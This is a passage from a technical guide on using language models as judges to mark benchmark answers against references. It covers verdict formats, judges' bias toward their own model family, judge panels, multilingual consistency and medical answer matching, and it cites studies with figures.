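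Random swaps overstate the risk for real benchmarks, where a wrong reference is usually an outdated or mistaken answer of the right kind. Plausible swaps are more like these errors, and they did less harm. The problem is also much smaller in models that reason before they answer. Choosing a larger model does not reliably solve it, because some larger judges did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

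Better instructions help somewhat. With GPT-4o on NQ-Open, a more direct instruction reduced the fall from 37 to 23 points for random swaps, but only from 13 to 11 for plausible ones. Adding worked examples reduced the fall from 37 to 33 points for random swaps but increased it from 13 to 16 for plausible ones.

A judge that overrides a wrong reference may mark that answer more accurately. But the score then also depends on the judge's knowledge, and a generator that makes the same factual errors as the judge will benefit. It is safer to use a separate run of the judge to flag references that look wrong, and have a person check them before marking starts.

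For short factual answers, a prompt that covers these points could read:

> Decide whether the candidate answer can replace the reference answer as a reply to the question. Treat the reference as correct, even if you believe it is wrong. Do not solve the question yourself. Ignore length, tone and hedging. Accept other names, formats and units for the same thing, and numbers within 1% of the reference. Reject a reply that leaves out something the question asks for, contradicts the reference or offers several alternatives. Explain your decision briefly, then write only MATCH or DIFFERENT on the last line.

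The evaluator should adapt the rules to the benchmark and test their wording on human-marked answers. The 1% tolerance, for example, would be wrong for dates.

### A yes-or-no verdict or a score

Feng and colleagues compared three forms of verdict, using the same model and showing it only the references. The first two columns below are shares of a full mark. The third is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

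| Verdict | Lost by correct answers | Given to wrong answers | Correct scores higher | Average change between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.018 |
| Five-point scale | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.021 |
| Score from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.016 |

Scoring was more lenient toward both right and wrong answers, and the average of the two errors was almost the same for all three forms. Scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better, which is useful for deciding which answers a person should check. For a benchmark that reports the share of correct answers, a yes-or-no verdict is simpler and lets the evaluator calculate sensitivity and specificity without choosing a cut-off.

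Khatore and colleagues found yes-or-no marking harder to manipulate than scoring from 0 to 1. This is partly due to their measure, which counted any increase in a score as a successful manipulation but required a yes-or-no verdict to flip from wrong to correct. Scoring from 0 to 1 still gave higher results overall, which fits the greater leniency in the table.

A middle course is to have the judge choose from fixed categories and let a program assign the points. Feng and colleagues tried this while using judges' marks to compare ways of estimating a model's confidence. When the judge marked on a five-point scale, its errors pushed the comparison away from the human result in 29 of 48 cases, compared with 4 when it only picked an error category. With another model as the judge, the counts were 21 and 4.

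Adding a "cannot judge" option can introduce bias. When Feng and colleagues ran several earlier judges twice, "cannot judge" was among the least repeatable verdicts, and 79% to 89% of the answers that received it were correct. Counting these answers as wrong would unfairly lower the generator's score, and dropping them would remove mostly correct answers. If the judge has this option, a person should grade the answers that receive it.

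### Reasoning before the verdict

FrontierScience and CorpusQA both have the judge write its explanation before its verdict. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it.

Reasoning doesn't always help. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B followed swapped references far better than the ordinary version. But when Lee and colleagues merely told GPT-4o to reason step by step, the effect depended on the type of swap. On SciQ, the fall in accuracy shrank from 22 to 18 points for plausible swaps but grew from 49 to 66 for random ones. When the reference looked absurd, working through the question seems to have led the judge back to its own answer. This is a good reason to ask the judge to reason about whether the two answers match, and to forbid it from solving the problem.

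The explanation can also be false, as in Mistral's claim about Stresemann. An explanation helps people see where a judge misread a rule, but a convincing one is poor evidence that the verdict is right. An evaluator with many answers can run the judge with and without reasoning on the human-marked sample, and pay for reasoning only if it reduces errors.

### Extracting the answer and the verdict

A program often has to extract the generator's final answer and always has to extract the judge's verdict. CorpusQA makes the answer easier to extract by requiring generators to end with it, after the words "The answer is:". A generator that ignores this format may lose marks for a correct answer, so the evaluator should send the whole reply to the judge whenever extraction fails.

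If a judge uses FrontierScience's labels, CORRECT and INCORRECT, a program that only searches for "CORRECT" will accept every answer, because "INCORRECT" contains that word. The program has to read the whole last line. Labels that don't contain each other, such as MATCH and DIFFERENT, are safer.

Small judges are more likely to break the requested format. Qwen3-4B wrote explanations when Khatore and colleagues asked only for a score, and a low output limit cut the score off. They raised the limit and took the last number in the reply. The evaluator should run the judge again when it gives no readable verdict, and report how many answers remain unmarked. Silently counting them as wrong would penalise the generator whose answers most often lead to unreadable verdicts.

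### Judges that favour their own family

Judges may prefer answers from themselves or from related models, but this is hard to measure because those answers may also be better. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, counting ties as half. The other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%, so the extra support from the Qwen judge was 7.6 percentage points.

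Calculated this way, the extra support ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. A simpler method compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives other families. It would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer's text was to the judge. On average, the judge assigned about twice the probability to each token (a word or part of a word) when the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but it suggests that hiding the generator's name won't be enough, because the wording could still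 influence the judge.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a program can check, such as writing without commas. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a requirement that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. On instruction-following tasks, this ratio was between 0.98 and 1.47 for the 12 judges, and it was clearly above 1 for only two.

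The ratios were often higher when judges had to say whether a program would pass a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. It may have missed the same bug both when writing the code and when judging it. A judge in answer matching is less likely to make this mistake because it can compare the answer with a reference.

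Pombal and colleagues found the bias to be significantly worse in pairwise judging than in pointwise scoring or rubric marking. More reasoning effort did not reduce it on the instruction-following tasks. The bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations whose rubrics leave more room for opinion.

Other studies found less self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were biased towards their own answers, that two weaker Claude models had almost no bias, and that Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern when its judges marked models from their own families. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in answer matching. Together these results suggest that the bias is strongest where the judge has the most discretion.

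The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being evaluated. This is often impossible on a large leaderboard, but the evaluator can have a second judge from another family mark a sample of the same answers. If each judge gives models from its own family higher marks than the other judge does, the scores need correcting.

### One judge or several

Combining several judges works well if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 90% of the time.

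Badshah and Sajjad reduced the computation needed for voting by calling a third judge only when the first two disagreed. This always gives the same verdict as using all three, because the third vote can't change the result once two agree. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral 7B were the first two judges, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the third. The judges were given the reference answers, and their verdicts were compared with the majority verdict of three human annotators.

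In all 16 combinations of four generators and four datasets, this method's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.01 to 0.14 higher than that of the best single model judge. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the first two judges disagreed on up to 20% of answers, so the method needed at most about 2.2 verdicts per answer instead of 3. On questions about recent facts, they disagreed on up to 44%.

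Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much less benefit from a larger panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or neither. The standard was the majority label from 100 human annotators. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes, and five were already worth 1.96. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

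The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

These results are compatible with those of Badshah and Sajjad. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" were reasonable minority views that several models shared. Such cases are less common when judges mark short answers against a reference. The small, older models that Badshah and Sajjad used also probably made more mistakes that the other models didn't share, so strong modern judges may gain less from voting.

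Panels can still reduce self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families, the bias fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Including accurate judges mattered more than having many families. Awuni and colleagues also found that changing the panel's makeup altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented every family equally.

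An evaluator with human-marked answers can identify the best single judge and use it alone, unless a panel does clearly better on the same answers. A second judge from another model family helps find answers that a person should check, but agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right. All nine of Kohli's judges chose the same label for 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

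## Judging answers in different languages

A model judge that marks English answers accurately may make more mistakes in Hindi or Yoruba. Researchers can't measure this by comparing a generator's scores across languages, because the generator may also answer worse in one of them. They therefore show the judge the same question and answer in parallel translations. If the judge accepts "the FBI" in English and rejects the same answer in Hindi, the cause is either the language or a fault in the translation.

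### The same correct answer in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test with five judges in 25 languages on five tasks: reading comprehension, school mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. Every answer was one of the dataset's own reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them. The judges were given no separate reference.

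Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Their abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the results in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. These low figures suggest that a judge's verdict depends heavily on the language.

But kappa also falls when nearly all verdicts are the same, as it did for the careful human raters who accepted 95% of answers. On XQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. If it had accepted that share at random, the chance of the same verdict in two languages would have been

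0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954.

With a kappa of 0.14, the actual agreement is 14% of the way from chance agreement to 1, or about 0.96. The last column below gives the actual agreement for all five judges, calculated the same way.

| Judge on XQuAD | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 97% | 0.30 | 96% |
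| Qwen2.5-72B | 93% | 0.36 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5 has the second-lowest kappa and the highest agreement. Llama's low kappa does reflect inconsistency, since its verdicts differ between two languages about 30% of the time. Agreement can't be used to rank the judges either, because a judge that accepts everything would agree with itself perfectly across languages. The test included no wrong answers, so it measured the judges' sensitivity but not their specificity.

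Agreement with the English verdicts was clearly lower in some languages than in others. On XQuAD, kappa between English and Spanish or German verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, one judge's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002. Aya Expanse, which had special multilingual training, was no more consistent than the other judges, and larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

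Fu and Liu tried two remedies. When GPT-4o explained its grades, its kappa on XQuAD rose from 0.25 to 0.32. They also took a majority vote of the yes-or-no verdicts from Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three on four of the five tasks, but more consistent than the best on only two. Voting is therefore mainly useful when the evaluator can't find out which judge is best.

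### Newer judges on right and wrong answers

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, the same two researchers and a colleague later added the missing wrong answers (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026). They paired each of 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages once with the correct option and once with a wrong one, and asked three judges whether the option was right. One judge, Jev, outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of text.

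| Judge | Youden's J | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.92 | 97.8% | 0.95 | $0.82 |
| Jev | 0.79 | 93.4% | 0.81 | $0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.66 | 85.7% | 0.63 | $0.16 |

These kappas are much higher than those from 2025, partly because the judges are newer and partly because half of the answers were wrong. If Jev accepted about half of the answers, its kappa of 0.81 means that it gave the same verdict in two languages about 90% of the time. GPT-4o gave the same verdict 91% of the time on XQuAD, but its kappa was only 0.37.

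The cheaper judges still had trouble with some low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. Jev gave the same verdict as in English for only 77.5% of the answers in Yoruba, but for 96.8% in Albanian, which the dataset also classes as low-resource.

The judges also made different kinds of mistakes. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were wrong where its English verdict had been right, and 1.4% were right where its English verdict had been wrong. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English but now accepted. These made up 8.25% of all its verdicts, compared with 1.03% for GPT-6.1. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English. An evaluator therefore needs to know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language.

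The judges in this test saw the four options but not which one was correct. Some of their errors may come from failing to work out the answer in Yoruba, which they would not have to do if they had a reference answer. The results are therefore a better guide to reference-free judging than to answer matching.

### Choosing between two answers

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise judging on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, professionally translated into 14 languages. Seven judges had to choose between the correct option and a wrong one, without a reference answer.

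When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more text online. Similarity to English may also matter.

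The gaps were largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, and smallest in mathematics and engineering. Zhou, Luo and colleagues attribute this pattern to cultural and social context. There is also less to translate in mathematical answers, so translation errors could produce the same pattern.

Such errors are common in MMMLU. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had native or fluent speakers check 24 of its questions in each of six languages. They found major defects in 2 of the English questions but in up to 10 of the Chinese and Hindi ones. Some translations had turned fractions into dates. They didn't check Swahili or Yoruba, but if those versions have similar faults, part of the gap comes from the questions rather than the judges.

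Zhou, Luo and colleagues also had judges compare an English answer with one in another language, and instructed them to disregard the language. When the question was in English, most judges still tended to prefer the English answer, so they did better when that answer was correct. When the question was in the other language, the preference depended on the judge. Aya Expanse still nearly always preferred the English answer, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, nearly always preferred the other one.

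In these mixed pairs, the language of the answers affected the verdict more than the language of the question did. It is unclear whether this also holds when both answers are in the same language, because the formulas for that case appear to swap the two effects, so that the one labelled as the effect of the question measures a change in the answers' language.

Judges might prefer English answers because English text is more predictable to them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which would explain 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The language of the answer explained some of the rest, especially for Yoruba. The link with perplexity could be stronger than measured, because the measurement relied on answers that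 GPT-4.1 had rewritten and nobody had checked by hand.

Two smaller studies also found that a judge's results can vary with the language. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good answers by cutting sentences, shuffling them, changing numbers, removing names or adding repetition. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B then chose between each original and its damaged copy. It picked the original 82% of the time in English and 84% in Hindi, but only 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it also gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped for only 48% of pairs.

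This method needs no human verdicts, but KC started from only ten answers per language, so small differences could be due to chance. The damage may also be unequal across languages, because one way of damaging the answers is to remove capitalised words, and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters.

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings. Model rankings by simple measures, such as variety of vocabulary, were consistent across the three languages, but rankings by coherence and instruction-following sometimes reversed. They attribute the reversals to the judging, but even with identical settings, a model could write better dialogues in Finnish than in Estonian. Judging parallel translations avoids this problem.

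### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that judges gave higher scores in lower-resource languages. They used requests and replies that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges scored the replies from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which output a number for the quality of a reply and are usually used to train other models, also scored them.

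For the same content, the prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between that share and the average score.

Yet the same models could usually tell which of two replies was better. This pairwise accuracy stays the same when a judge raises both scores by the same amount. Suppose a judge gives two English replies 3.4 and 2.6, and their Hindi translations 3.9 and 3.1. It picks the better reply in both languages, but if the pass mark is 3, it accepts only one of the English replies and both Hindi ones.

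Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages, which about half of the replies met. Acceptance rates then differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, although pairwise accuracy (how often a model picks the better of two replies) was often above 90%. In a safety test, one reward model picked the better reply for 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones, but it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

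The gap was smaller in newer prompted judges, at 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 points for the thinking version of Qwen3-32B.

*MuRating* (2025) found a similar contrast between scores and pairwise verdicts. GPT-4o judged 200 pairs of English texts translated into Arabic and 200 translated into Spanish. Its scores for the same text varied across languages, mostly for texts of middling quality, while its pairwise verdicts were more consistent.

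The higher scores may occur because a model applies a lower standard in languages where it is less certain what good writing looks like. In the test by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, languages whose replies were harder for the model to predict did get higher scores. But within a single language, chat replies that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

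### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured how high its scores are. In the same language, a judge can be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and also give higher scores. It would then accept many wrong answers, as Jev did.

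The two tests also differed in languages and tasks. Hindi and Hebrew, which got some of the most generous scores, have far more text online than Yoruba, the language in which pairwise judges did worst. The pairwise test covered factual knowledge, while the scoring test included chat and safety, where quality is more a matter of opinion.

The preference for English answers in mixed pairs is harder to reconcile with higher scores for Hindi, because a Hindi reply that earns an extra half point might be expected to beat its English translation. In the scoring test, the request, reply and scoring rules were all in Hindi, and the judge was not given the English version. It may have applied a lower standard to Hindi there and still preferred English when given both versions. Neither study tested the same answers both ways, so this explanation is a guess.

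The direction of the bias also varies between judges and types of answer. Yeom and colleagues compared M-Prometheus with human reviewers on free-text answers to questions about particular cultures. M-Prometheus accepted the same share of answers as the reviewers when the requested language was English, but a share 14 percentage points lower when it was Hindi. On multiple-choice questions it was far too lenient, and its marks reduced the gap between English and Hindi questions from 20 points to 4. The figures for single languages rest on about 50 answers each, but they give good reason not to assume that a judge is always lenient in Hindi.

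### The language of the instructions

The question, the answer and the judge's instructions can each be in a different language. Yeom and colleagues varied each of these separately across six languages. Ten small models answered questions and then estimated the probability that their own answers were true. In one extreme case, a model gave a correct French answer a probability of 1.00 when the instructions were in English or French, and less than 0.001 when they were in Chinese or Hindi. On average, the language of the instructions changed the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy by at most 4 points.

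*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages. Instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's score fell by 2.16. The judges scored the same answers each time, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another.

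A higher score isn't necessarily a more accurate one, so Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of translations into African languages. The table shows the correlations.

| Instructions | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with the role of an expert translator | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English, with a note not to penalise the language | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
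| In the language of the answer | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translate into English first, then judge | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Three of the four judges did best with English instructions that included an expert role, while Gemma did best with instructions in the answer's language. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so Aya's poor result may partly reflect bad translations.

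Liu, Fan and Fu found that translating the instructions made almost no difference to Jev's performance. Its average of sensitivity and specificity was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. The translated instructions also made the input 13.5% longer. English is therefore a sensible starting point, but evaluators should test it with their chosen judge.

The poor result for translating before judging is less relevant to short factual answers. The human ratings covered how natural a translation sounded, and much of that is lost when a judge translates the text back into English. The meaning of a short answer such as "the FBI" should survive translation much better than the style of a paragraph. The judge also had to translate and mark in one reply, whereas an evaluator could use a separate translation system.

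### Matching names, dates and numbers

The rule for answer equivalence is the same in every language, but a judge applying it across languages can't rely on how similar two answers look to decide whether they agree.

| Difference | Reference | Candidate | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | FBI | ФБР (Russian) | Yes |
| Calendar | 1998 | 2541 (Thai Buddhist calendar) | Yes |
| Grouping of digits | 120,000 | 1,20,000 (Indian style) | Yes |
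| Decimal mark | 1.5 | 1,5 (German) | Yes |
| Number word | one billion | eine Billion (German) | No, it means a trillion |
| Inflection | Helsinki | Helsingissä (Finnish, "in Helsinki") | Yes |
| Similar names | Shaanxi | Shanxi | No, they are two Chinese provinces |

Names often have several accepted spellings in another script. The composer Tchaikovsky also appears as Chaikovsky and, in German, Tschaikowski. A judge that rejects every unfamiliar spelling is too strict, but accepting any similar spelling would lead it to confuse Shanxi with Shaanxi, which are different Chinese provinces. Adding the name in its original script to the reference gives the judge a more definite form to compare against.

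Lists of accepted alternative names need the same care. Yeom and colleagues used a version of TriviaQA with translated questions and reference answers, but its lists were only in English. A Hindi answer that used a common nickname was therefore less likely to match than its English equivalent. Native speakers can add the missing names when they check the translations.

Years from different calendars are harder to compare when they start on different dates. The Thai year 2541 corresponds to 1998, but the Iranian year 1377 ran from March 1998 to March 1999. If the reference is "1998", the answer "1377" could refer to an event in 1998 or 1999. The evaluator can store the event's full date and accept the Iranian year if it includes that date. Code should convert the dates for the same reason that it should convert units.

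Comparing numbers can fail, even with a tolerance, when languages write them differently. In German, "1.234" usually means 1234, so a program that reads it as an English decimal makes the answer a thousand times too small. The digits may also be in another script. The program needs to be given the language of the answer before it compares the values.

Inflection is the biggest problem for string comparison. A Finnish speaker asked which city hosted an event may answer "Helsingissä", which a search for "Helsinki" would miss because the stem changes. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the token F1 score depends on how the program splits the text. Evaluators can expect to send more answers in these languages to a model judge.

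A correct answer may also be in the wrong language. Yeom and colleagues found that 61% of the answers their reviewers checked were in the requested language, and only 34% when that language was English. They instructed their judge to ignore the language if the facts were right. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' on 82% of the answers in the requested language, 74% of those in another language and 70% of those that mixed languages.

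It is best to judge separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is in the requested language. If a single mark covers both, a model that knows the answer but replies in the wrong language gets the same mark as one that doesn't know it. The exception is a question about words themselves. For example, "lake" is incorrect if the question asks for the Finnish word for a lake.

### A procedure for each language

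*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mention model judges, only 33 focused on multilingual settings or low-resource languages and used a model to evaluate answers or other texts. The survey may have missed some relevant work because it searched only titles and abstracts and didn't include the names of languages in the search.

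Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Some did this only in English. For example, one judge rated dialogue in five languages, but its developers checked it only against an English benchmark. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages, such as Nepali and Yoruba.

An evaluator who wants to use a judge in several languages can proceed as follows.

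1. Write the rules for scripts, spellings, calendars, numbers and answers in the wrong language before marking begins. Include an example in each language.
2. Have native speakers check the translated questions and reference answers, and correct or remove faulty ones in every language, so that the versions stay parallel.
3. Start with English instructions, and leave the question, reference and candidate in their original language. Name that language in the prompt. Keep the verdict labels in English so that one program can read them all.
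4. Collect answers that the generators actually wrote in each language, and have two native speakers mark them. Include plenty of wrong answers. If a judge rejects 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity still runs from about 0.79 to 0.96.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each language. If either is much lower than in English, try translated instructions, an expert role or a stronger judge on the same answers.
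6. Try translation before judging only if those changes fail. Use a separate translation system and give the judge the original as well, because a translator may silently correct a mistake or choose one meaning of an ambiguous word. Keep this step only if it reduces errors on the human-marked answers.
7. If the judge gives scores, set a separate pass mark for each language, using the human verdicts.
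8. If no native speaker can check a language, report its results separately and label them as unchecked.

An evaluator who can't afford a strong judge in every language can use one only for the doubtful cases. When Liu, Fan and Fu sent GPT-6.1 the roughly 10% of answers on which Jev's confidence was lowest, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen answers raised it only to 90.2%.

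Zhou, Resck and colleagues adjusted the scores for each language and reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. They could aim for equal rates because the replies were translations of each other. A generator's own answers, however, may really be worse in Hindi than in English, and pass marks that accept the same share in both languages would hide the difference. The evaluator should instead choose the pass mark for each language that best separates the answers native speakers accepted from those they rejected.

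The pass mark should also depend on the language the benchmark lists for the question, not on automatic detection. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put English text around Hindi content, a detection tool labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Under the lower English pass mark, the share accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

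## Judging answers in medicine, finance and other specialist fields

Deciding whether a difference between two answers matters can take specialist training, even when the judge has the reference answer and doesn't need to work out how to treat a disease itself. For example, "epinephrine" and "adrenaline" are the same drug, but "heart attack" and "cardiac arrest", which many people use interchangeably, are different emergencies with different treatments.

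Omissions are harder to judge. If the reference answer recommends amoxicillin unless the patient is allergic to penicillin, a reply that leaves out the allergy warning has most of the same words but could harm someone. Leaving out the brand name would make no difference. Bulian and colleagues' definition of equivalence requires a candidate answer to keep all the relevant information, but only someone who knows the field can tell which information is relevant.

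A reference answer may also reflect one country's practice. For a simple bladder infection, French guidelines have favoured fosfomycin and British ones nitrofurantoin. If a French answer key lists only fosfomycin, a judge that follows it will reject nitrofurantoin, which many doctors would prescribe.

### One medical pair

A question from a French medical test describes a 60-year-old man with growing difficulty swallowing and asks how a doctor can perform an indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the voice box. The reference answer is either a laryngeal mirror with a head-mounted light or a nasofibroscope. One model answered endoscopy or a visual examination with a laryngoscope.

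A nasofibroscope is a thin, flexible endoscope inserted through the nose, so "endoscopy" loosely covers it. The reply doesn't mention the mirror, unless "visual examination" stands for it. The word "laryngoscope" counts against the reply because it usually means the instrument for *direct* laryngoscopy. The physician who marked the reply accepted it, and rejected "irrigation of the tongue, the pharynx and the larynx", which names the right anatomy but no way of looking at it.

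A general reader could reject the second reply but would struggle with the first, and another physician might have decided it differently.

### Five hundred French answers

The example comes from *Who Judges the Judge?* (March 2026), in which Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues tested answer matching on French medical questions. They took 100 open-ended questions from an existing dataset and collected answers from five small models, including two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. A specialist in neurovascular medicine marked whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to the reference. The model judges had instructions in English and had to reply with only a 1 or a 0.

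The physician accepted 150 answers. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that the physician also accepted, and recall is the same as sensitivity. The specificity values are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 32% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 44% | 90% | 76% |
| Qwen-80B | 65% | 56% | 87% | 78% |
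| MedGemma-27B | 52% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 98% | 25% | 47% |
| Phi-3.5-mini after training | 52% | 63% | 75% | 71% |

Accuracy is misleading here, because a judge that rejected every answer would score 70%. GPT-5.1 scored only seven points more. It rejected 102 of the 150 answers that the physician accepted, even though the prompt allowed missing details as long as the reply was acceptable. MedGemma-27B (0.44) and Qwen-80B (0.43) had a higher Youden's J than GPT-5.1 (0.28), but all three were far from the near-perfect matching that Chandak and colleagues measured on mathematics.

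Similarity measures correlated even less with the physician's verdicts. ROUGE-L and BLEU, which count shared words and phrases, had correlations of 0.25 and 0.17, and BERTScore had 0.15, compared with 0.38 to 0.45 for the four larger judges.

### The generator changes the judge's errors

The judges' error rates depended heavily on which model wrote the answer. MedGemma-27B accepted 92% of the correct answers from the ordinary Qwen generator but only 47% of those from a medically trained version of it. Gemini's sensitivity ranged from 24% to 54% across the generators. Answer length may explain part of this variation. The medically trained versions of Llama and Qwen averaged about 120 and 300 characters per answer, while the other three generators averaged between 1,600 and 1,900.

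Belmadani and colleagues' detailed results give only weak support to their conclusions that MedGemma-27B was the more consistent judge and that Qwen-80B favoured answers from its own family. MedGemma-27B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 40 to 67 across generators, while Qwen-80B's ranged only from 53 to 67. Qwen-80B, GPT-5.1 and MedGemma-27B all scored highest on answers from the ordinary Qwen generator, so those answers may simply have been easier to judge.

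Each of these figures is based on 100 answers, of which the physician accepted between 15 and 37. The 47% for MedGemma-27B is 7 of 15 answers. The broad pattern is credible because it appears with every judge, but the exact percentages could easily change with another set of questions.

### Training a judge for the field

Before training, Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, accepted almost every answer. Belmadani and colleagues trained it on 184 examples. A clinician had marked 100 of these, which used questions from a different source than the test's and answers from a model not used in the test. The team made 42 more by swapping answers between questions to create clear mismatches, and the other 42 by having GPT-4o paraphrase the reference answers.

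In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the verdicts. The second stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model generated several verdicts per example and received a reward of +1 for each right one and −1 for each wrong one, with a small bonus for the correct format. Accuracy rose from 47% to 54% after the first stage and to 71% after the second.

Most of that gain came from rejecting more answers. The trained judge rejected 174 more wrong answers, but also 52 more right ones. Its J rose from 0.23 to 0.38, which is a real improvement for so little data and puts it ahead of GPT-5.1 on this test. Its sensitivity ranged from 93% to 100% across generators before training and from 31% to 81% afterwards, so the results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that training made the judge less dependent on the generator.

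Results for medical models are mixed. MedGemma-27B did well here for its size, but OpenBioLLM-70B was close to chance at spotting incomplete advice in a study described below. Medical training seems to be a reason to consider a model as a judge, but not enough reason to choose it.

### One physician as the standard

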